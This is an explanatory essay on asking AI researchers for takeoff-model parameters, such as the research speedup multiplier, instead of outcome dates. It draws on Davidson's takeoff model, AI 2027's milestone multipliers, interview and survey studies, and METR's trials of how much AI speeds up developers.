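# Asking AI experts for model parameters instead of outcomes

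## Parameters, outcomes and the models that connect them

Forecasts of artificial intelligence come in two main forms. A surveyor can ask researchers when an event will happen, such as machines outperforming people at every task. Or a modeller can write equations for how AI research proceeds, ask researchers for the numbers that go into them, and compute the date. The event and its date are an outcome, which is something in the world that a model predicts. The numbers that go into the equations are parameters, which fix how the quantities in a model respond to one another, for example how much faster research goes when the number of researchers doubles. Statisticians use the word "elicitation" for a structured procedure that turns a person's judgement into a number or a probability distribution. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021), a review of the practice,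 counts both the questioning and any computation that converts the answers into a distribution as part of elicitation.

Outcome questions are easy to ask, but the answers are hard to use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even when the definition stays the same, the framing of the question can shift the estimates by ten to fifteen years. A respondent who says 2047 has also combined her views on chips, investment and algorithms into one number, and readers can't recover those views from it. If chip supply stalls next year, they can't tell how far the date should move. A modeller with separate parameters can change one and run the equations again, though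 the accuracy of the result then depends on the equations.

Modellers have to ask for these numbers because much of their work concerns an unprecedented situation, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Past growth rates come from a period when people did nearly all of that research, so extrapolating them assumes that automating the research won't change the growth rate.

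Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the problem using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the other inputs stay fixed. They multiply the elasticities along the loop from better algorithms to more capable AI and back to better algorithms, then add the direct effect of existing algorithms on finding new ones. With no growth in staff or chips, progress accelerates if the total exceeds one and slows if it is less than one. In older industries the direct effect has been well below one. There is very little historical evidence on the loop that runs through capable AI.

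### A small model of research

Suppose a laboratory's research output depends on labour (the work of human or AI researchers) and experiment compute (the processing power they use to test their ideas). If labour grows tenfold and experiment compute stays fixed, how much does research output grow?

One possible answer is that labour keeps a constant proportional pull. Every extra one per cent of it adds the same percentage to output, however lopsided the mix becomes. Economists write this as the Cobb-Douglas function, with L for labour and E for experiment compute:

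output = L^a × E^(1−a)

The parameter a, a number between 0 and 1, is the elasticity of output with respect to labour.

Another possibility is that researchers start to queue for the same chips, and extra hands add less and less. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, allows for this with a second parameter, p:

output = [a L^p + (1−a) E^p]^(1/p)

When p is negative, the scarcer input limits output, and even unlimited labour can't raise research output above a ceiling that depends on the amount of compute. As p approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When p is positive, labour substitutes for compute more easily than in Cobb-Douglas. Many papers report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−p), instead of p. A negative p corresponds to a σ below one.

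Let L and E both equal 1 today, let a be 0.5, and keep compute fixed. Research output, as a multiple of today's, then comes to:

| p | Labour up 10% | Labour ×10 | Labour ×100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 1.05 | 4.6 | 35 | no ceiling |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.05 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| −0.5 | 1.05 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.05 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A ten per cent rise in labour has the same effect in every row, to two decimal places, so someone watching a laboratory through ordinary changes in staffing would have almost no chance of telling the rows apart. But the effects of a hundredfold rise, the relevant case if AI systems take over the work, differ by a factor of almost eighteen. In the bottom row, the elasticity with respect to labour falls from 0.5 to about 0.01 as labour grows a hundredfold, so a value measured correctly today would be badly wrong after that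 growth.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. With raw compute as the second input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which corresponds to the top row of the table. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the scale of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

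Neither estimate is easy to trust. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they took a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that every firm in every year used one third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. The first estimate is doubtful because adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the result, which should not happen if raw compute is the right input. Choosing between a 35-fold gain and no gain therefore depends on a judgement about which equation describes research.

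### Davidson's takeoff model

A complete model contains many such numbers. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) modelled takeoff speed, or how long the world would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His model tracks effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

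Two parameters set how far AI has to advance. The first is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's median estimate was 10^36 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) with 2020 algorithms. The second is the gap between that requirement and the requirement for AI that can do only 20 per cent of the tasks. In the simulation, spending, better hardware and better software raise effective compute from the lower requirement to the higher one, and progress speeds up along the way as AI takes over research tasks.

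Davidson's estimate of the size of the gap shows what setting a parameter by judgement involves. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as its predecessor GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He also got an estimate of about two from brain sizes, by "extrapolating heroically", as he put it, from a link between brain volume and IQ. He settled on four, and thought anything from one to eight plausible. For the drag from tasks that AI cannot yet do, he used a CES function with an exponent of −0.5, as in the third row of the table. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AI workers, without additional machines and equipment, would raise GDP about sixfold and make hardware research about a hundred times faster.

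To turn these ranges into a forecast, Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameter values, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. In the median run, AI could automate all cognitive tasks by 2043. When he lowered the median training requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 operations, the date moved to about 2034. He also varied the parameters one at a time and found that the training requirement and the gap, neither of which anyone had observed, had the largest effect on takeoff speed.

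Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* put the equations on a website where visitors can enter their own values. This makes it easy to see how the results depend on judgement, but it doesn't help visitors decide which values to enter. Other models use similar figures, but this is weak evidence for the figures because the models share a guess. The distribution over training requirements came from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, which compared AI training with the computation in brains and in evolution. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Epoch AI's later GATE model used the same method.

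### How near a parameter lies to observation

An observable quantity is one whose value people could in principle measure and settle without accepting any particular model. Parameters vary widely in how close they come to that standard.

Some parameters have been measured in the past. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that the amount of training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But someone still has to decide whether the old rate applies to the new case. Cotra started mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved about every 16 months, and assumed slower progress for the harder task of training transformative AI. Davidson followed her and assumed that software efficiency doubles every two and a half years, or grows about 30 per cent a year, although most measurements in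 specific domains suggested a doubling every one to two years.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective written in 2026, compares that 30 per cent with Epoch AI's later figure of a threefold gain each year. It also recounts how John Crox put Epoch's growth figures into Davidson's model in 2025 and got a date of 2030. So the costliest error found so far concerned a parameter for which data already existed, and the wild guesses did less damage. (The new date matches current opinion better. That is not yet a check against the world, since 2030 has not come.)

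Other parameters can be measured now, but mostly by companies that do not publish them. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI developers how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside their laboratories, how they divide research spending among staff, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. In a provisional calculation, they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores, and find that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They infer from the gains engineers report that the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. They add that it has been rising, so even a good measurement this year would not establish its later value.

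Other numbers could be observed only in a hypothetical world. The research speedup multiplier is the pace of AI progress with AI assistance divided by the pace without it, with other inputs held fixed. Surveys ask researchers what it would be in a laboratory where AI does all the research. If such a laboratory existed alongside an identical one without AI, an observer could compare the two. Davidson's training requirement is even further from anything observable, because it supposes that experts in 2020 received an enormous supply of compute and two to five years to experiment with it, which no future event will bring about.

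The remaining parameters exist only inside a model. Mikkola and colleagues point out that the weight of a star has a meaning outside the statistical model used to estimate it, whereas parameters in less precise theories often have meaning only within their model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October 2026 model, contains a "capability elasticity", the percentage by which a one per cent rise in the level of technology shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do. Someone who doubts that research divides into such tasks has no value to report. The exponent p poses a similar problem, because its value depends on whether E stands for chips or for large experiments. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* notes that its measures of AI capability come from the growth model and are "mostly not straightforwardly measurable". Some statisticians would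 therefore ask experts only about observable quantities and work out the parameter from the answers.

### Quantiles and calibration

An expert's single best guess doesn't show how sure she is, so elicitors usually ask for quantiles instead. Her median is the value she thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below her 5% quantile, and a 5% chance that it is above her 95% quantile. To take an invented example, an expert might give 1.5, 4 and 30 as her 5% quantile, median and 95% quantile for the research speedup multiplier. A modeller could then fit a distribution to these values and draw from it in a simulation.

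A range is less useful without a probability attached. Davidson's "one to eight orders of magnitude" could be a 90 per cent range or a 50 per cent range, and anyone who uses it has to decide which. His simulated takeoff times do come with probabilities. Of the runs that reached full automation before 2100, 10 per cent took less than 0.8 years, 50 per cent less than 2.9 years and 90 per cent less than 12.5 years. Leaving out uncertainty in the parameters entirely is worse. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, criticised Cotra's model for treating compute prices and algorithmic efficiency as single fixed values. That model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

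How much to trust stated probabilities depends on their calibration, which is how closely they match how often the events occur. If an expert gives 5% and 95% quantiles for a hundred quantities, about ninety of the true values should fall between them. If only fifty do, she is overconfident. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. For example, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated.

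Checking experts' calibration requires true values to compare with their estimates. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the weaknesses of AI forecasting, but they mean forecasts of outcomes, which at least resolve when their dates arrive. An estimate of the multiplier for a fully automated laboratory may never resolve, and a parameter that exists only inside a model has no event to score it against. An assessor can still test the same experts on related quantities that can be measured, such as next year's growth in algorithmic efficiency, but has to assume that skill on those questions carries over to the parameter.

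## What experts say when asked for a research speedup multiplier

A researcher who says that AI has made her three times faster may mean that one task, such as coding an experiment, now takes twenty minutes instead of an hour. She may also mean that she does her whole job three times faster, including meetings and reading, or that her company now makes three years' progress in one year. The research speedup multiplier refers to the company's progress, and it can stay close to 1 even when people finish some tasks several times faster. Anyone who asks for it therefore has to find out which speedup the respondent meant.

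### From faster tasks to faster progress

Suppose that coding takes 40 per cent of a researcher's hours and that AI makes it three times faster (both numbers are invented). Work that took 100 hours now takes 73.3, with 13.3 for coding and 60 for everything else. The labour speedup, which is how much faster she does her whole job, is 100 divided by 73.3, or about 1.36. Even if coding took no time, the speedup would be only about 1.67.

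The laboratory's progress also depends on its compute for experiments, which hasn't changed. If output follows the Cobb-Douglas function with a labour exponent of 0.5, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.36^0.5, or about 1.17. With an exponent of 0.3, the factor is 1.10. So a threefold gain on the task speeds up progress by 10 to 17 per cent, depending on the exponent, which nobody has measured well.

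The share of hours is the easiest of these numbers to find out, but researchers disagree even about that. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers how their work divides into tasks. They described forming hypotheses as vital but quick, and coding and debugging as slow, even for senior people. Owen then showed them tasks that an AI system might one day do alone, such as changing one component of a language model and testing the result. One researcher said this would automate 60 per cent of their time. By the formula above, that means a labour speedup of 2.5 and, with an exponent of 0.5, a progress speedup of about 1.6. Another thought it would save only "hours or days in a multi-month project".

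Owen's respondents were judging GPT-4-era tools, so their forecasts are now mostly of historical interest. One called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent over five years an extremely optimistic upper bound. Two others expected that within that time agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions.

The formula also assumes that AI changes only how fast people work. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, object to the common argument that if AI can't speed up a task that takes a tenth of researchers' time, progress can't become more than ten times faster. They imagine an AI that is poor at carrying out experiments but superb at choosing them. Even if carrying out experiments still took half of everyone's time, progress could more than double because researchers would learn more from each one. This seems right, and it means that time shares don't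 strictly limit the multiplier. But estimating the multiplier then requires estimating the value of better choices, which is harder to measure than hours.

### What four researchers said about the present

*Takeoff Forecast* is part of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon surpass humans at everything. The team needed the current multiplier as the scenario's starting point. In late 2024 they sent four researchers at leading AI companies a form with an optional question about the "current productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance". The question was about the whole company, and the answers centred on about 1.15. A fuller list of answers, collected up to March 2025, includes the values 1.05, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.

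The organisers thought these answers were too high. Replies to other questions on the form led them to suspect that at least two respondents had not understood the difference between a labour speedup and a speedup of overall progress. They also expected that people who did understand it would correct too little for the compute and data that AI leaves unchanged. They couldn't ask respondents about this because no conversation accompanied the form.

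AI 2027 gave a progress speedup of 1.05 for December 2024, well below the survey. Part of the gap came from the baseline, because the survey asked for a comparison with a company that had no AI released after 2022, whereas AI 2027 excluded only AI released after 2023. The rest came from the judgement of the organisers, who could not say exactly how they had got from the survey's number to 1.05, but thought they had made their own estimate and used the survey as a rough check. If all respondents had reported a labour speedup of 1.2, converting it to a progress speedup of 1.05 would require a labour exponent of about 0.27, so the correction includes a guess about another parameter.

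The present multiplier ought to be the easiest one to estimate, since the respondents work in the companies concerned. But they experience only the company with AI, so even this answer includes an imagined comparison. (METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has used a trial and a survey to study how much AI helps people now.)

### Thirty copies of every employee

Takeoff models need the multiplier for a laboratory in which AI does all the research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews about that case with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine replacing each person at the company with 30 digital copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the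 copies would run on additional chips.

The interviewer first asked about a real project that had taken the researcher at least a month, and how long it would take in the new situation. To gauge the overall pace, the interviewer then asked how long the company would need to make the progress that would normally take 3, 10 and 30 years. Dividing the normal time by the new time gives a multiplier.

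| Researcher | Speedup of a past project | Overall progress | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 years' worth in 2; 10 in 4–5; 30 in 10 | 1.5; 2–2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 5 years' worth in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8–11, perhaps far more | 60 years' worth in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 years' worth in 0.3; 10 in 3–4 | 10; 2.5–3.3 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 years' worth in 1; 10 in 1–2 | 3; 5–10 |

Forethought summarises the answers as 2 to 20 times faster, with a high degree of uncertainty, though the lowest single answer is 1.5.

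For three of the five interviewees, the multiplier depends on the length of the period. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times faster, but that leaves about three years for the next seven years' worth, which is little more than twice the normal pace. Researcher 1's multiplier rises from 1.5 to 3 as the period gets longer. Either pattern could be reasonable. One interviewee expected diminishing returns once the company had used up the readily available improvements, unless compute grew to match. Another expected a new paradigm, comparable to the transformer (the design behind current language models), which abundant labour would help find sooner. A modeller who takes a single number from these interviews first has to choose a period, and that choice matters about as much as the choice of interviewee.

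Some of the answers also look rounded rather than calculated. Researcher 5 said their company would take one year to make three years' worth of progress, and that ten years' worth might also take one year. Together, these answers imply that the last seven years' worth could take no time.

The answers vary widely enough to cover most of the production functions a modeller might consider. In the CES function, with equal weights and fixed compute, a 900-fold increase in labour raises output 30-fold if p is zero, 3.7-fold if p is −0.5 and twofold if p is −1. In the Cobb-Douglas function, an answer of 1.5 corresponds to a labour exponent of 0.06, and an answer of 20 to 0.44. The interviewees were estimating AI progress as a whole, part of which comes from larger training runs, so the exponents for research alone should be somewhat higher. The five people's answers therefore don't narrow the parameter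 down much, even if each person thought carefully.

The interviewer also asked about separate gains, such as experiments without bugs, better design, smaller experiments and better allocation of resources. Researcher 3's answers multiply to between 400 and 20,000, compared with a direct answer of 20. Researcher 5's multiply to about 1.5, less than the direct answer. The products are unlikely to match the direct answers exactly, because most of these answers covered only the experimental part of a project and the gains overlap. For example, a well-designed experiment also has fewer bugs in the broad sense that some interviewees used. But a gap of a factor of twenty or more suggests that Researcher 3 was not deriving either answer from the other.

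Much of what the interviewees knew from working inside the companies concerned compute. One said that experiments already wait in a backlog, so more labour would not bring enormous speedups. Another pointed out that some techniques fail in small models but work in large ones, which limits how much a company can learn from small experiments. The interviewees disagreed over how far 900 times as much thought could make up for the shortage of chips, and no laboratory has had enough labour to test this. One argued that many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that a company with more thought available might run more of those.

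The answers about past projects are uncertain, even though the researchers knew how long those projects had taken and what had held them up. The answers range from 1.5 to 11, and Researcher 3 allowed that an eight-month project might take only two to seven days, which would be a speedup of 35 or more. Differences between the projects explain some of the range. The rest must come from what the researchers imagined the copies doing, which a good memory of the project doesn't help them predict.

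Several interviewees also had trouble with the scenario. One thought it highly unlikely that AI workers would match human ones in everything except speed. Others said that a company with so much labour would use it to get more compute, although the scenario fixed compute growth at the recent rate. It is hard to tell whether they based their numbers on the scenario's conditions or on the future they thought more likely. Forethought says it found the five interviewees through its professional networks, and that their views best represent researchers who expect relatively quick progress over the next decade.

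### How AI 2027 set its multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland used these interviews in a forecast. They defined the multiplier as the number of weeks it would take, without AI released after 2024, to match one week of progress with it. Their definition covers only software, meaning algorithms and data. They assigned a multiplier to each of four milestones.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
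| Superhuman coder | 5 | guesses about the effects of fast, cheap coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | small surveys and the Forethought interviews |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | a survey on differences among human researchers |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | extrapolation from the previous step |

For the superhuman coder, they guessed at several effects. A company could give all its chips to its best team for a while, because the team would no longer leave the chips idle while writing code. They put this gain at a factor of 1.5 to 3. Smaller experiments, less waste and more elaborate designs would increase the speedup, while blind spots shared by identical copies would reduce it. Their combined estimate was 5.8, which they lowered to 5 and called "just a guess".

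The same approach gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, but Kokotajlo and Lifland set this aside because it "feels too high" and relied on two other calculations.

One of these started with polls on compute, in which six AI safety researchers had estimated how fast their work would go with a tenth of their compute. The median was 0.6 of the current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 for frontier research, where experiments need more compute. They then extended the estimate to a thirtieth of the compute, at which they expected 22 per cent of the current speed. Their formula actually gives 26 per cent, but the error is small compared with the uncertainty in their guesses. Researchers who think 30 times faster have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought, so progress would go 30 × 0.22, or about 7, times faster. They multiplied this by 3 for having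 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then roughly halved it for the loss of diversity, which gave a multiplier of 26.

The other calculation started with a typical overall speedup of about 5 from the Forethought interviews. It doubled this because about half of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which the extra workers would not speed up. Multiplying by the same 2.5 for quality then gave 24.

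Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two results were so close, and settled on 25. The agreement is weaker support than it looks because both calculations include the factor of 2.5. Only the calculation that starts from the polls includes the discount for lost diversity, although Forethought's interviewees had also imagined copies of a whole varied staff rather than of the best researchers. The same discount would reduce the figure of 24 to about 12.

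Kokotajlo and Lifland based the factor of 2.5 on a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best person there than if everyone were at the median. The median answer was 6.25, and they used its square root because today's staff is already a mixture. For research taste alone, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, the median answer was 3.25. They define a superintelligent AI researcher as better than the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median, so they multiplied 25 by 3.25 squared, or roughly ten, and got 250. After reducing a larger extrapolated figure, they multiplied by a further eight to reach 2,000.

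The question to the eight friends has a firmer basis in experience than the one about 30 copies. People who share an office see whose experiments work, and companies pay some researchers far more than others. But nobody has seen a company staffed only by its best people, and those people may do so well partly because colleagues take on the other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland make a larger leap when they apply a ratio found among humans to machines beyond the human range. They argue that returns to research taste show no sign of levelling off among the best people, which is some evidence about the next step up but very little about the fourth milestone.

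To get dates, they estimated how long humans alone would need for each step with fixed hardware, then ran a simulation in which the multiplier rises smoothly from one milestone's value to the next. For the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher, the simulation shortened 19 years of human-only work to about 0.3 years. If every multiplier were half as large, every step would take twice as long. But the simulation used a single value for each multiplier, so the wide ranges around the dates leave out one of the main sources of uncertainty. Kokotajlo and Lifland list it among the things they had no time to model. Three professional forecasters who considered the same step gave medians of 11.5 years for humans alone and one year with AI. Dividing the first median by the second gives a rough average speedup of 12, compared with about 60 from the AI 2027 figures.

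In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and pointed readers to a new model.

### A tenfold speedup as a yes-or-no question

Researchers have put a simpler question to larger samples. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report surveys by the research group AI Impacts of people who publish at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Some respondents read an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could within five years "cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster", and rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer in both years was "even chance", defined on the form as 41 to 60 per cent.

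Reading this as a median multiplier of about ten has two problems. First, technological progress includes medicine, energy and everything else that depends on physical trials, so a tenfold speedup there is a stronger claim than a tenfold speedup in AI software. Second, the respondents were judging an argument rather than estimating a number, so someone who accepts the feedback loop but expects a factor of five has to decide whether "broadly correct" covers that.

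The median was also the same in 2016. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, respondents' forecast date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, but their view of how such machines would affect the pace of progress stayed in the same band. Perhaps respondents learned from new AI systems about how soon automation would come but not about its effects. Or those with no firm view may have chosen the middle of the scale, which would produce the same result.

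AI Impacts published a newer wave of its survey in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, it covers 1,580 respondents and moves the forecast date for machines that outperform humans at every task another five years earlier, to 2042. The survey team thinks researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where the team draws its sample. The survey therefore probably misses many of the people who have seen the most AI-assisted research at the frontier.

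### How far ahead researchers can see

Unlike a number on a form, an interview can show where a researcher stops being confident. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier AI companies, four who had left them, and nine academics. The interviewers asked how automated research would change the rate of AI progress but did not ask for a multiplier.

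Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path in which AI first helps with coding, then takes over parts of projects, and finally runs the research by itself. Their predictions diverged after that point. One scientist at a frontier company thought a model that is really good at coding would already be close to doing machine learning research. The scientist said of the period after that, "I view it as an event horizon", and could not picture what something improving itself so quickly would look like.

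One participant expected tools that would make their own coding five times faster, and another suggested watching for when AI gives researchers a tenfold uplift. Both figures concern tasks or labour. People who use coding assistants every day can imagine a better one by extrapolating a little from their experience. To estimate the multiplier used in takeoff models, they would have to predict how the whole company's progress would change once there are no human researchers left to assist.

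Fifteen participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already generate plenty. One PhD student doubted that AI would learn this soon, because most ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and even experts with decades of practice struggle to pick those out. This skill affects the multiplier because, when coding takes almost no effort and compute is scarce, progress depends on which experiments the company runs. A respondent can know how long experiments queue and how much colleagues differ in research taste, yet have no basis for estimating how well AI will choose experiments.

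Field and colleagues also found that people at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. A participant from a frontier company attributed this to first-hand experience of seeing arguments against further progress fail one after another. Others said that strong believers tend to leave academia for these companies, and that the companies need to impress investors. If company researchers give higher multipliers than academics, the reason could therefore be better information or the beliefs that led them to take the job.

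## How well people judge the speedup they already experience

Nobody can check an estimate for a laboratory that doesn't exist yet, but researchers can measure how much AI speeds up work today. If people misjudge a speedup they have experienced for months, there is less reason to trust their estimates of much larger ones. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that tested how well people judge their own speedup. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how much AI helps programmers now. It is still relevant here because, as far as METR knows, no other study has compared people's beliefs about their own speedup with a field measurement of that speedup.

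### Sixteen developers, with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the average project had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden, and recorded their own times. Because they had defined the tasks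 before the coin flip, writing longer code or making more small changes would not count as higher productivity.

| | Change in time when AI is allowed | As a speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief after the study | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

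The confidence interval for the measured effect is 2 to 39 per cent more time. By the end, the developers had done about half of their tasks with AI allowed and half without it, but this had barely changed their view.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged the difference that AI made. This is harder to learn because a developer does each task only once. Someone who has just spent 90 minutes on a bug with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without AI, so they can only guess at the time saved or lost.

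The outside experts did worse, although they had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. None of them took part in the trial, so their error can't have come from how working with AI felt during it. Earlier studies may have misled them, since most had found gains, including speedups of 21 and 56 per cent on artificial coding exercises.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the projects were large, complex and full of unwritten conventions that the tools didn't know. The tools were also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of their suggestions. The fifth cause was overoptimism about AI, because developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. It is still unclear why they didn't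 notice. Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, said in an interview for Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial does not fully explain the gap between perceived and actual speed. Some developers found work with AI less tiring, which may have made them think they were working faster.

### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer trusted the design. With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new recruits took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more), so neither result rules out a slowdown.

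METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because the people and tasks that AI helps most are missing. The design required developers to do half their tasks without AI, and a growing share of those METR approached would not agree to that. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse. Some developers also couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent did it.

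The argument that the estimates are too low relies on developers' expectations. Developers stayed out of the study or withheld tasks because they expected AI to help a great deal, and in the first trial such expectations had been wrong even about the direction of the effect. Still, a developer who compares two hours with 20 hours is probably right about which is faster. The true effect is therefore probably larger than METR measured, but nobody knows by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalysed the data, filling in the missing tasks and developers with values that deliberately lean towards large gains, and estimated a speedup of 20 per cent.

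Researchers can also get around the refusals by letting everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study from November in which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of working time to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. A series of such comparisons could track how much each new model adds. But the pilot covers a single task, and it can't measure how much faster people are than they would be with no AI.

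### Three times faster, up to twice as valuable

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. One question was how long the tasks they now do would have taken without AI, and the median answer was three times as long.

Three other questions were about value, meaning whatever respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. They also estimated how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The medians for these questions ranged from 1.4 to 2.

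Speedup and value differ because people take on work they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of her week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and does everything else at the old pace. Without AI, this week's tasks would have taken 3.9 times as long (0.9 + 0.1 × 30). But she would not have built the website without AI, and if it adds little to her research, the value of her week has hardly changed.

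In a note on how people switch between tasks, METR (2026) separates three quantities: the time saved on the tasks people did before AI, the time saved on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work. If people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce the most value, the change in value lies between the two time savings.

The note illustrates this with an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half making code changes. A document takes her an hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. Without AI she finishes 4 documents and 0.8 code changes a day, and with AI she finishes 4 of each. The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours, a speedup of 1.67. The new day's work would once have taken 24 hours, a speedup of 3. If value is the square root of the product of the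 two quantities, it has risen by a factor of 2.24. So the engineer could truthfully report a threefold speedup on her current work while producing little more than twice the value.

In practice, people don't know exactly how much AI helps with each task, so the change in value can fall outside those bounds. A developer who wrongly believes AI saves time on a task may switch to it and produce less.

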